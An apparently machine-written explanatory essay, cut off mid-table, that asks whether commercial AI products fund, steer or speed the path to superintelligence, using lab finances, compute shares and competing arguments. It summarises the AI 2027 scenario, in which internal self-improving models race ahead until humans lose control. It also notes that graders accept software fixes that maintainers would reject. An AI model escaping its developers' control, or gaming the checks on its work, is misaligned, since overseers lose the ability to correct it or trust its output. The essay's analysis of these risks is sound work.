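# Does Commercial Deployment Drive the Path to Superintelligent AI?

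## The claim and how it can be tested

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts how, in 1965, the statistician Irving John Good described a machine that could improve its own design, with each version building a cleverer one, until the process became an "intelligence explosion". Several companies now say they want to build superintelligence, and they also offer AI assistants to more than a billion people. The claim is that selling these assistants pays for the development of superintelligence, shapes it and makes it happen sooner. The rival view is that superintelligence will come from work inside the labs, and that the products are a side business or even take resources away from that work.

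### Labs, deployment and compute

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI lists five developers that probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI distinguishes this from having the best models, which these developers do not necessarily have.

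Commercial deployment means making a model available to users outside the company, paying or free, as a product or service. Internal deployment means a lab using its own models for its own work. A model can have one without the other. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

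Internal deployment matters here mostly because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to its models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined how much this speeds up development in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative could be interpreted in several ways, so this figure is an informed judgement. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of that evidence.

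Compute is the other word that everything later depends on. It means the chips, data centres and electricity that labs use to train and run AI models. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), divides a lab's compute among three uses:

- Serving customers, which means running trained models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The technical name for running a trained model is inference.
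- Capability research, which means training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods.
- Safety research, which means making models less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, alignment (work to ensure that a model's goals are the ones its developers meant it to have) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings).

Research compute, which a lab uses to run experiments and train new models, covers both kinds of research. All three uses compete for the same chips, so a chip that is serving customers on any given day is not available for experiments. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in its registration statement (Form S-1), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes that phrase, along with Anthropic's remark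 that its demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply.

### From research labs to product companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015), and they had human-level AI in mind from the start. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

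That expectation did not hold as compute grew. OpenAI later created a for-profit entity that capped investors' returns and left control with the non-profit board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it did so because it needed "to pay the bills" (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Those bills have since grown, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

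OpenAI released ChatGPT, which CTV News describes as its first consumer product, in November 2022. By early 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one weekly user in eighteen had a subscription. Businesses supplied more than 40 percent of its revenue. Later that year it announced that it had passed one billion active users and two million businesses. Users without subscriptions brought in little money directly, though OpenAI had begun to try advertising. If they matter to the path towards superintelligence, it is mainly through the data they supply and the market position they give the company.

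Anthropic has tied itself most closely to the stock market. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

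This history fits the claim that products drive the research, but it also fits a weaker claim, that the labs turned to commerce to fund research they already wanted to do. OpenAI's ambition predates ChatGPT by seven years, and its founders took up commerce because the research cost more than donors had promised. The history does not show whether the labs could have funded the research another way.

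### Four causal links

The claim that products drive the research combines at least four claims: revenue and the hope of revenue pay for compute, people's use of the products supplies data and exposes faults, customer demand steers labs towards some abilities and away from others, and rivalry between labs sets the pace of research. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

Money is the easiest of these to observe. The link would be supported if labs' compute grew in step with their sales, investors committed funds because of those sales, and labs with weak sales dropped behind. In Epoch AI's account, ChatGPT and similar models gained hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue, investment in data centres followed, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. A developer that raised comparable sums with nothing to sell would count against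 the link, as would a parent company that paid for frontier research out of an older business such as advertising. The obvious case to watch is Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Hetzner quotes them. It plans a "straight shot", an attempt to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. If investors will fund a straight shot because they expect the superintelligence itself to earn money, then the prospect of revenue is enough to attract funding, and labs don't need to sell products now.

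Products also use some of the compute that they bring in. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. A lab with no customers could give all its compute to research. With Gan's split, products therefore leave more compute for research only if they make the lab's total compute more than 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times what it would have been without them. That is not a large multiple for a company growing as fast as these, but rising sales alone do not show that a lab has reached it.

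The data link concerns what a lab learns from deploying its models. It underlies the policy of gradual release that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means putting successively stronger models into public use so that developers and society can learn from each. The best evidence for the link would be an ability or safeguard that internal testing had tried and failed to improve, but that improved after release in a way the lab could trace to its users. Evidence against it would be models that improve just as fast on other data. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, used no human games and still beat its predecessors, although Go has clear rules and a winner, and most work does not. Labs can also pay people to talk to their models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic did this for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Nobody seems to have measured what deployment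 adds beyond such substitutes. For safety, Gan has to assume that half of the learning at the normal level of effort needs no dedicated compute, and gives the example of what a lab finds out by studying its deployed models.

The demand link is harder to test, because labs themselves want the ability that customers have lately wanted most. Epoch AI singles out coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out with little supervision) as the source of explosive growth in 2026. But much of AI research is software engineering, so even a lab with no customers would have good reason to train coding first. Progress in coding therefore supports the demand link only weakly. The evidence would be stronger if an ability that sells well but does nothing for research, such as a pleasant conversational manner, improved faster than equally trainable abilities that nobody buys. Evidence that a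 lab changed its training plans after looking at its sales would also support the link, while evidence that a lab kept putting large amounts of compute into something its customers did not ask for would weaken it.

Then there is rivalry. Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if rivals were not a concern. A lab that brought a release forward or cut its testing short after a competitor's launch would be evidence of racing, and so would a lab that declined to slow down unless others did. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, finds the second of these in Anthropic's filing: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as unwilling to pace itself alone, and as expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. (A filing is also a pitch to investors, which is a reason to check it against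 conduct.)

Haste alone does not prove the link, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the incentive to race into impatience for the reward, danger that falls on other people, and the contest itself. A monopolist could have the first two, and the contest need not be commercial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race between states, presumably the United States and China, which would shorten the time for alignment work and draw resources away from safety even if neither government had customers. If labs would hurry just as much because of such a race, competition for customers explains less of their haste than it seems to.

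### What would have happened without the products?

All four links are claims about how the actual world differs from one nobody can observe, in which developers sold nothing along the way. The question is what developers would have built in that world, and when. People tend to use the word "drives" for three different answers.

Commercial deployment could drive the path to superintelligence in three ways. It could speed progress, so that superintelligence arrives earlier than it would without products. It could change the kind of systems labs build along the way, or the kind of superintelligence that results. Or it could be necessary, so that without products superintelligence would never arrive, or would arrive too late to matter for present decisions.

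Commercial deployment could speed up progress toward superintelligence, change its direction, or be necessary for it, and each of these claims could be true without the others. Products that only brought in money might speed up progress without changing its direction. Products that used up chips and engineers might change the direction and slow progress down. The claims also require different evidence. If a developer that had never sold anything built a superintelligence, that would show that commercial deployment isn't necessary, but sales might still have saved every other developer ten years.

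The estimated effect of deployment also depends heavily on what "without the products" removes. If only ChatGPT had never launched, another company would probably have launched a popular chatbot a little later. Without any chatbots, Google and Meta would still have large businesses that run on AI, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Without any hope of profit, only governments and donors would be left to fund AI. The effect of deployment looks larger the more one removes, so an estimate is of little use unless it specifies the alternative.

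A large loss of compute also doesn't necessarily cause a long delay. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts, and sets it at 18 months at full speed. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research then delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because growing compute makes up much of the loss. But under the same equations, the 18 months would become about 32 if compute stopped growing at the start. These numbers rest on assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that if products affect the speed of development, they probably do so more by keeping compute growing than by the amount of compute they add in any one year.

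### Measuring the priority given to safety

Competition may also change how carefully labs build AI. No single measure shows how much a lab prioritizes safety, so researchers have to use four imperfect ones: the share of compute and staff devoted to safety, the time the lab allows for testing, the releases it delays or limits, and the commitments it keeps or changes. A low score on any of these does not by itself show that competition is the cause, since a lab without rivals might also neglect safety. Stronger evidence would be a change, such as less testing when a competitor catches up, or a difference between labs under more and less commercial pressure.

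Safety's share of compute depends on which total is used. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on what Gan describes as best-effort labels. If research used half of all compute, safety's share of the total would be about 3 percent. Labeling is also difficult because some safety work makes models more capable. An imperfect figure is still better than none, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. Staff are also hard to classify this way, and a headcount doesn't show how many chips those people get.

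Testing time means the interval between finishing a model and releasing it, or the period in which outside testers have access to it. A shorter interval can mean less careful testing or faster automated tests, so the number of days needs to be read alongside a description of what the testers did.

Delayed and limited releases are better evidence, because the lab gives something up. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up. But a lab short of chips has a commercial reason to limit a release, whatever reason it announces. A lab can also use a model internally while holding it back from customers. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance in capability. A delayed release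 addresses the first danger but may not reduce the second.

Commitments can be tested most precisely when they contain a number. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Hetzner reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the safety team, resigned in 2024 and accused the company of breaking the promise. Outsiders could hardly verify this without the company's compute records, but the pledge did give a figure to check those records against. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 offers less to check. Six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

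## The arguments for and against products as the route to superintelligence

The simplest argument that products lead to superintelligence is about money, and most of the others assume that somebody is paying for the research.

### Each model pays for the next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One explanation for why companies would still build it is that each more capable model brings in more money than the last, which pays for the next model's chips. At some point a model becomes too dangerous to survive, but nobody knows which one it will be. So at each step a company weighs a likely gain against a danger that may be several models away, and no company has a reason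 of its own to stop. *Book Review*, a long commentary on the book, quotes the key sentence: "And up until that unknown point, AI is very valuable." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says that the incentives are enormous and the brakes are weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves only partly accept explanations of this kind. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons that Google would destroy the world anyway, so one might as well take the salary. They think this happens, but that as a general account it is "somewhat overdoing things". Their own explanation is mostly psychological. Inventors quite often hurt themselves with their inventions, as the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier did when an experimental engine exploded and killed him in 1930. AI researchers have also grown used to odds that would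 be intolerable to bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. And most of the people who fully believed in the danger in 2015 didn't start AI companies.

If that is right, the labs would probably continue even with a weaker profit motive, as long as someone funded them. Revenue would then matter more as a source of funding than as their reason for continuing.

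The weakest premise is that each model earns more, because a model can bring in more revenue and still lose money. *AI #141*, a news commentary from late 2025, reports that OpenAI lost over $10 billion in a single quarter and planned to lose over $100 billion more. At that point investors were paying for the next model because they expected later ones to earn a great deal. The argument still holds if expected earnings fund the next model, but it is more fragile, since investors could lose confidence even while the models kept improving.

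Cheap competitors are another problem. The blogger thomaaaskirk points out in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that customers care about the cost per task, which is the cost per token (the word fragments that models read and write) times the number of tokens used. If tokens become half as expensive but a new model uses four times as many, the task costs twice as much. Meanwhile, rivals can distil the model, which means training a cheaper one to imitate it. If the copy is nearly as good, prices fall towards the cost of running the chips, leaving labs with profit margins as low as an electricity company's.

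Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop, and its advantage over copies earns the lab an extra $1 billion a month. The lab would need to keep that advantage for ten months to recover its costs. Copying shortens the advantage, and larger training runs raise the cost. A lab could therefore be unable to afford a model that it knows how to build.

However, a lab that fears cheap copies can also try to get ahead again. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, the version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that today's labs can keep their market share only through constant progress. Price competition therefore pushes a well-funded lab to hurry and a poorly funded one to give up on the frontier. This is a good reason to doubt that the cycle must continue, but it doesn't show that the cycle is about to end.

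### Cheap, narrow and engaging products

An older doubt is whether there is commercial demand for general intelligence at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a part. He argued that people pay for finished tasks, so developers have little reason to build a single agent with broad goals of its own. He thought the collection could still reach human level and eventually do almost anything, because one of the services would be developing new services. His argument implies that commerce would change the form superintelligence takes more than it would delay it.

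Others go further and argue that commercial incentives draw developers away from superintelligence, because a cheap model that answers routine questions, or one that is pleasant enough to hold people's attention, earns more than a far more capable one.

So far the market has favoured general models more than this suggests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in mid-2025, contrasts chatbots with the narrow prediction tools of the 2010s. To adopt one of those tools, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire IT staff and train its doctors. With a chatbot, a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. One general model also lets a developer spread the cost of training across translation, law and programming. Cheap models often depend on general ones too, because a developer has to build the large model before anyone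 can distil it into a smaller one.

This doesn't show that customers will pay for ability far beyond the best humans. Past a certain point, most office work, such as writing an email, can't get much better. But some buyers, such as drug companies, would pay for that ability, and the labs themselves might too. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that the leading companies' stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can do, so they may build it before customers ask for it.

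The labs' commercial behaviour is poor evidence that superintelligence is far off. A company that expects to build superintelligence in three years still has to pay for electricity until then, and may want money more urgently than a company that expects nothing unusual. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* collects examples of people making the faulty inference, such as the claims that if superintelligence were near, Google wouldn't rent its AI chips to Anthropic and nobody would be hiring lawyers for a stock market listing.

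### Funding by states

If money from products and investors ran out, governments could still fund AI development. A commenter on *Finance and AI timelines* argues that the United States and China would both use state funds to keep going, because neither would accept losing to the other. If governments see advanced AI as a matter of national power and can afford to fund it, superintelligence doesn't require a consumer market.

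Governments have paid for projects on roughly this scale. The Apollo programme cost about $260 billion in 2020 dollars over 13 years, or about $20 billion a year. That is less than half of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026, but a government that felt threatened could presumably spend more.

It is harder to believe that a government would have started. The United States paid for Apollo after the Soviet Union had put a satellite and then a man into orbit. Politicians took notice of AI largely because of a product, ChatGPT. State funding has also tended to come after private funding. The US Defense Department's AI contracts of July 2025, worth $800 million, went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, as the AI Futures Project notes. Other customers and investors had already financed these firms' research.

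So state funding is a fairly strong argument about what would happen if the market failed now, but a weak one about what would have happened if there had never been a market. It also offers little reassurance about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations.

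### Why OpenAI and Anthropic say they sell products

The companies give reasons besides money for selling products. OpenAI's reason is that gradual release is safer, as Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). Developers can't foresee in the laboratory everything people will do with a model or every way it will fail. People and governments also adapt better to a series of small changes than to one enormous one.

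Gradual release helps the public adapt only if the public sees roughly what the lab has. If a lab keeps its best model internal for a year, the public adapts to a weaker one and may still face a large, sudden change. Labs sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with the internal model it disclosed in August 2026. There are good safety reasons for this, so a careful lab will be less able to follow a policy of gradual release as models become more dangerous.

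The other difficulty is that releases attract investment and provoke rivals, so society gets more warnings with less time between them. Altman's answer in 2023 was that it was safer to start early and progress slowly, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare chips that would let a new method improve very suddenly. This was reasonable at the time, but the success of the products then helped to pay for a huge expansion of data centres, which created the stock of chips he had expected to avoid.

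Anthropic's case is more openly about competition. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to work on such models. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 adds that revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. On this view, powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, so it is better to have a safety-minded lab at the frontier than to leave it to others, and a lab can't stay there without selling products.

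The claim here that most needs defending is that powerful AI would come just as soon without Anthropic, because another serious competitor gives the others a reason to speed up. Earlier, people who were worried about superintelligence also helped to create companies that are now racing to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *Book Review*, recall that MIRI introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to their first major funder. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

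Anthropic's defenders can reply that it doesn't help if the most careful people leave. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* made this point about campaigns to shame AI companies, which it said would mostly hurt the companies that can be shamed. It imagined a single team with a clear lead, which could study safety at its own pace and would not have to deploy anything until it was confident. This is a much stronger argument for a lab that is far ahead and can wait than for one in a close race that has to keep releasing products to pay for staying in it.

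Anyone can use the same reasoning. Elon Musk said he entered AI because it was happening whether he took part or not, and "I'd rather be a participant" (quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*). When every company goes ahead because it expects the others to, that expectation becomes true partly because they all hold it. The obvious way out is a rule that applies to all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that voluntary restraint isn't enough and calls for both voluntary measures and binding government action.

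### Practice on real problems

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that money can't buy everything a lab needs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His argument has three premises: AI systems become good at the things they get to practise, labs have nothing suitable for a model to practise on for most kinds of work, and neither faster learning nor simulation can make up for this. He concludes that a datacentre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would produce a superintelligence that is good at tests, and would not quickly produce one that is good at nearly everything.

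The evidence that AI learns by practice is that its abilities are uneven. Reed mentions Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's attempts. Mechanize says an engineer may spend a week building one environment to fix one failure observed in a frontier model. Fixing failures one at a time would be an odd way to make progress if models were developing a general ability.

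On the lack of data, Reed distinguishes text about a task from a record of the task. The internet has plenty of code, which is the work itself. It also has plenty of advice on how to negotiate, but few records of complete negotiations and their results. Training a model on such advice is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Reed sees the same problem in the card game Dominion, where a model can write persuasively about strategy and still play badly.

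The usual reply is that future models will learn from much less data. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why AI should stop at human efficiency. It adds that a better learner might extract something useful from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. Reed would answer that no amount of efficiency helps when the relevant data don't exist. The teenager is an imperfect counterexample, because they have already had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. And the ChatGPT conversations exist only because OpenAI released a product, so that example partly supports Reed's position.

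The next suggestion is simulation, but Reed worries that a lab can't tell whether a simulated skill is real. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If the gap is that wide in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, it should be wider in politics. Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information comes into existence only when people make choices in a market, so a simulator can't reproduce preferences that nobody has formed yet.

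The premise looks weakest for continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A model with this ability could be released with little knowledge of business and learn it quickly. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and says that evolution had one. But humans evolved to solve problems like finding food and getting along with relatives, and they can now run airlines. That suggests that a general ability to learn can carry over to problems very unlike the ones that produced it.

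Reed's argument also supports some kinds of deployment more than others. Reed accepts that labs could recreate parts of the economy for themselves, and gives the example of Ukraine, which holds battlefield data that AI developers want. Neither involves selling subscriptions. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof, as it did for the proofs of 2026, so a model can practise without customers. A chat assistant may also be a poor source of the missing data, because someone can ask it how to handle a difficult client and never report what happened. If Reed is right, the valuable products are agents that complete jobs inside a company and learn the outcomes, with customers who agree to share the results. Reed calls part of the argument a guess, and the claim that ability developed in a lab won't transfer is the part that most needs evidence.

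### Research inside the labs

The AI Futures Project, a Californian research group, takes nearly the opposite view. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises the group's prediction as AI agents that beat humans at virtually every task within two years, followed by an arms race between the United States and China.

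The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes its research on methods about 50 percent faster. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace, and the company keeps this model to itself. Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, brings the speed to about four times normal. That summer OpenBrain releases a smaller, cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public and moves on to Agent-4. By then research runs at about fifty times its normal speed, making roughly a year's progress each week. The story ends either with the race continuing and humans losing control, or with the developers pausing at the last minute to fix their models' goals. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even this better ending is a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for.

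The story builds on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and adds a reason to expect it inside the labs first. Labs can use a new model for their own work the day it is ready, because this use faces little regulation and their staff know how to use it. Their models can therefore become far more capable than anything the public uses, and customers matter mainly because they pay for the chips before the explosion begins. The AI Futures Project thinks adoption matters most in the labs, the government and the military, and can come later in shops and factories.

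By October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was describing the present stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which also fits the scenario. That speedup falls between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027, although the scenario compares research with and without AI help, whereas METR compared one year with another.

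Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect much slower change, object that AI developers already rely heavily on AI. They expect its role to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but compares its growth curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how steep the growth will be.

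A stronger objection concerns the step from AI research to everything else, which Reed questions and the scenario expects to take only about a year. An AI that is excellent at designing training methods might still have nothing to train on in a field such as diplomacy. Reed also mentions other people's concerns that research may run short of compute for experiments and that each further improvement may be harder to find. Either problem could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking.

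Calling products "only" a source of finance can also be misleading, because years of selling assistants could determine which company starts the process first, and when, even if the models learned nothing from users. If the process starts once a lab has good enough models and enough chips, the lab that has attracted the most money will probably start it first.

### Slow spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues more broadly that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It presents this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A normal technology can still be important. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan expects AI to automate large portions of human occupations, but the argument is that this will take a long time.

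In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the world when people put it to use, and that people are slow to do so where mistakes can cause serious harm. They had reviewed about 50 applications in which software predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Generative AI has spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of US adults had used it by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

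"AI as Normal Technology" argues that "superintelligence" is a poor guide to this debate, because intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale and what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In its view, humans have gained power through technology without becoming much cleverer, and could go on doing so with AI.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these people hadn't waited for their institutions to approve. It also argues that although it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, so intelligence can be unclear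 in close cases and still be a useful concept for very large differences.

The AI Futures Project seems right that superintelligence is a meaningful concept, since one can doubt that it is possible or near without finding the word meaningless. The two sides are partly counting different things as adoption. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a plan has adopted AI in one sense, but the hospital hasn't let it decide anything. High usage refutes the claim that people avoid AI in serious work, but we can't infer from it how soon they will let AI act alone.

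Slow adoption is not a direct argument against products as a route to superintelligence, because a lab could build an extraordinarily capable system while most of the economy carried on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument about slow adoption would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks arise mainly from use.

The argument does bear indirectly on the route to superintelligence, through how AI learns. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improved through practice, using data collected as they drove, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't risk expanding each round too quickly. If AI has to learn most valuable skills this way, safety rules and cautious customers will slow the growth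 of its capabilities as well as their spread. This may be the best evidence for Reed's position, although Narayanan and Kapoor weren't trying to explain how superintelligence would arrive.

### The wrong method

All of these arguments treat today's products as at least a step in the right direction, but some well-known researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and scaling means making them bigger with more data and compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language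 models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, because language models were absorbing everyone's attention and labs had stopped publishing their research.

Together, these views form an argument that commerce delays superintelligence, even though the companies selling language models say they want it. According to this argument, language models can't become superintelligent, but their commercial success draws money and researchers away from methods that could.

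Results from 2026 weaken the first of these premises. Systems built on language models have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, which would be surprising if the approach were a dead end. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and describes the view that it will as largely a hunch. But critics can fairly reply that today's systems are no longer just scaled-up imitators, because labs now train them heavily by trial and reward, which is closer to what Sutton wanted. Because LeCun included the word "just", his sentence could turn out to be true even if a descendant of ChatGPT became superintelligent.

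Even if superintelligence requires a new method, the wait may not be long. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how new the method would have to be, and lists the landmarks that led to modern language models: the transformer, which is the network design they use (2017), chatbots that learn from human feedback (2022), and models that reason at length before answering (2024). These landmarks came five years and then two years apart, so another change of that size might arrive before people agree on whether it is necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* that researchers have a good record of getting past obstacles, and that far more of them are now trying.

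*Foom and Doom 1* considers a more radical break: a future method that learns without imitating people and goes from barely useful to superintelligent in a short time. Such a method would have no profitable middle stage, and so no products along the way. A commenter replies that researchers could probably combine it with imitation, or with language models, which would make the change smoother. Existing products would then be useful to the new method.

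The claim about money and talent depends on a fixed supply of both, but the boom has enlarged that supply. According to the notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's article, private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and the number of research teams had grown sixfold. Researchers who reject scaling have raised billions, and even a smaller share of a much larger total can give them more than they would have had without the boom. Chollet's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the commercial value of a discovery gives labs a reason not to publish it, and no amount of investment makes up for ideas that other researchers never see.

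### Which arguments conflict

Many of these arguments concern different causal links, so several could be true together.

| Argument | Link | What it implies about products |
|---|---|---|
| Each model pays for the next (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Money | They speed up progress |
| Gradual release (OpenAI) | Learning from use | They make progress safer |
| A safety-minded lab must sell (Anthropic) | Money and rivalry | They keep a careful lab at the frontier |
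| Practice on real problems (Reed) | Data | Some form of deployment is close to necessary |
| Research inside the labs (AI Futures Project) | Money | They pay for the chips at first |
| Cheap and narrow products (Drexler and others) | Demand | They change the direction, or stop short |
| Slow spread (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Effects of AI, and data indirectly | They change the world slowly |
| The wrong method (LeCun, Sutton, Chollet) | Direction | They delay superintelligence |
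| Funding by states | Money | They are not necessary |

The sharpest conflict is between Reed and the AI Futures Project, who make different predictions about what happens once AI does most of the research inside a lab. The AI Futures Project expects the lab's models to also become far better at work that has no automatic scoring and no public archive, such as running a company, before anyone has deployed them in that work. Reed expects little improvement in such work before deployment. AI's successes in programming and mathematics are not evidence for either view over the other, since both predict them.

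OpenAI's case for gradual release also conflicts with the *AI 2027* scenario. If the best models stay inside the lab while they improve, the public can't adapt to them one by one.

The participants disagree less on other points than the tone of the debate suggests. LeCun could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about money and still conclude that it is funding a dead end. State funding contradicts only the claim that products are necessary. Reed's argument also fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If AI must learn from use, and use spreads slowly, then broad superintelligence is a long way off, even if the labs do research as fast as they can.

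Anthropic's position is unusual because it depends on one of the other arguments being true of its competitors. A safety-minded lab would have much less reason to keep up with competitors that were about to run out of money, or were spending it on a method that couldn't work.

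## What company accounts show about money and computing power

Until October 2026, most of the evidence on whether AI products pay for AI research came from leaks and estimates. That month Anthropic filed its registration statement, and a week later it added results up to the end of September. These accounts cover the months when its sales overtook its spending on compute, so they are a good test of the argument that revenue from each model funds the next.

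The table compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on compute and infrastructure, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from the amended statement, as reported in Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, and some earlier ones come from Gan and from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Several are differences between published totals. The compute figure for the last quarter of 2025 is rougher because it relies on Epoch AI's full-year estimate.

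| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
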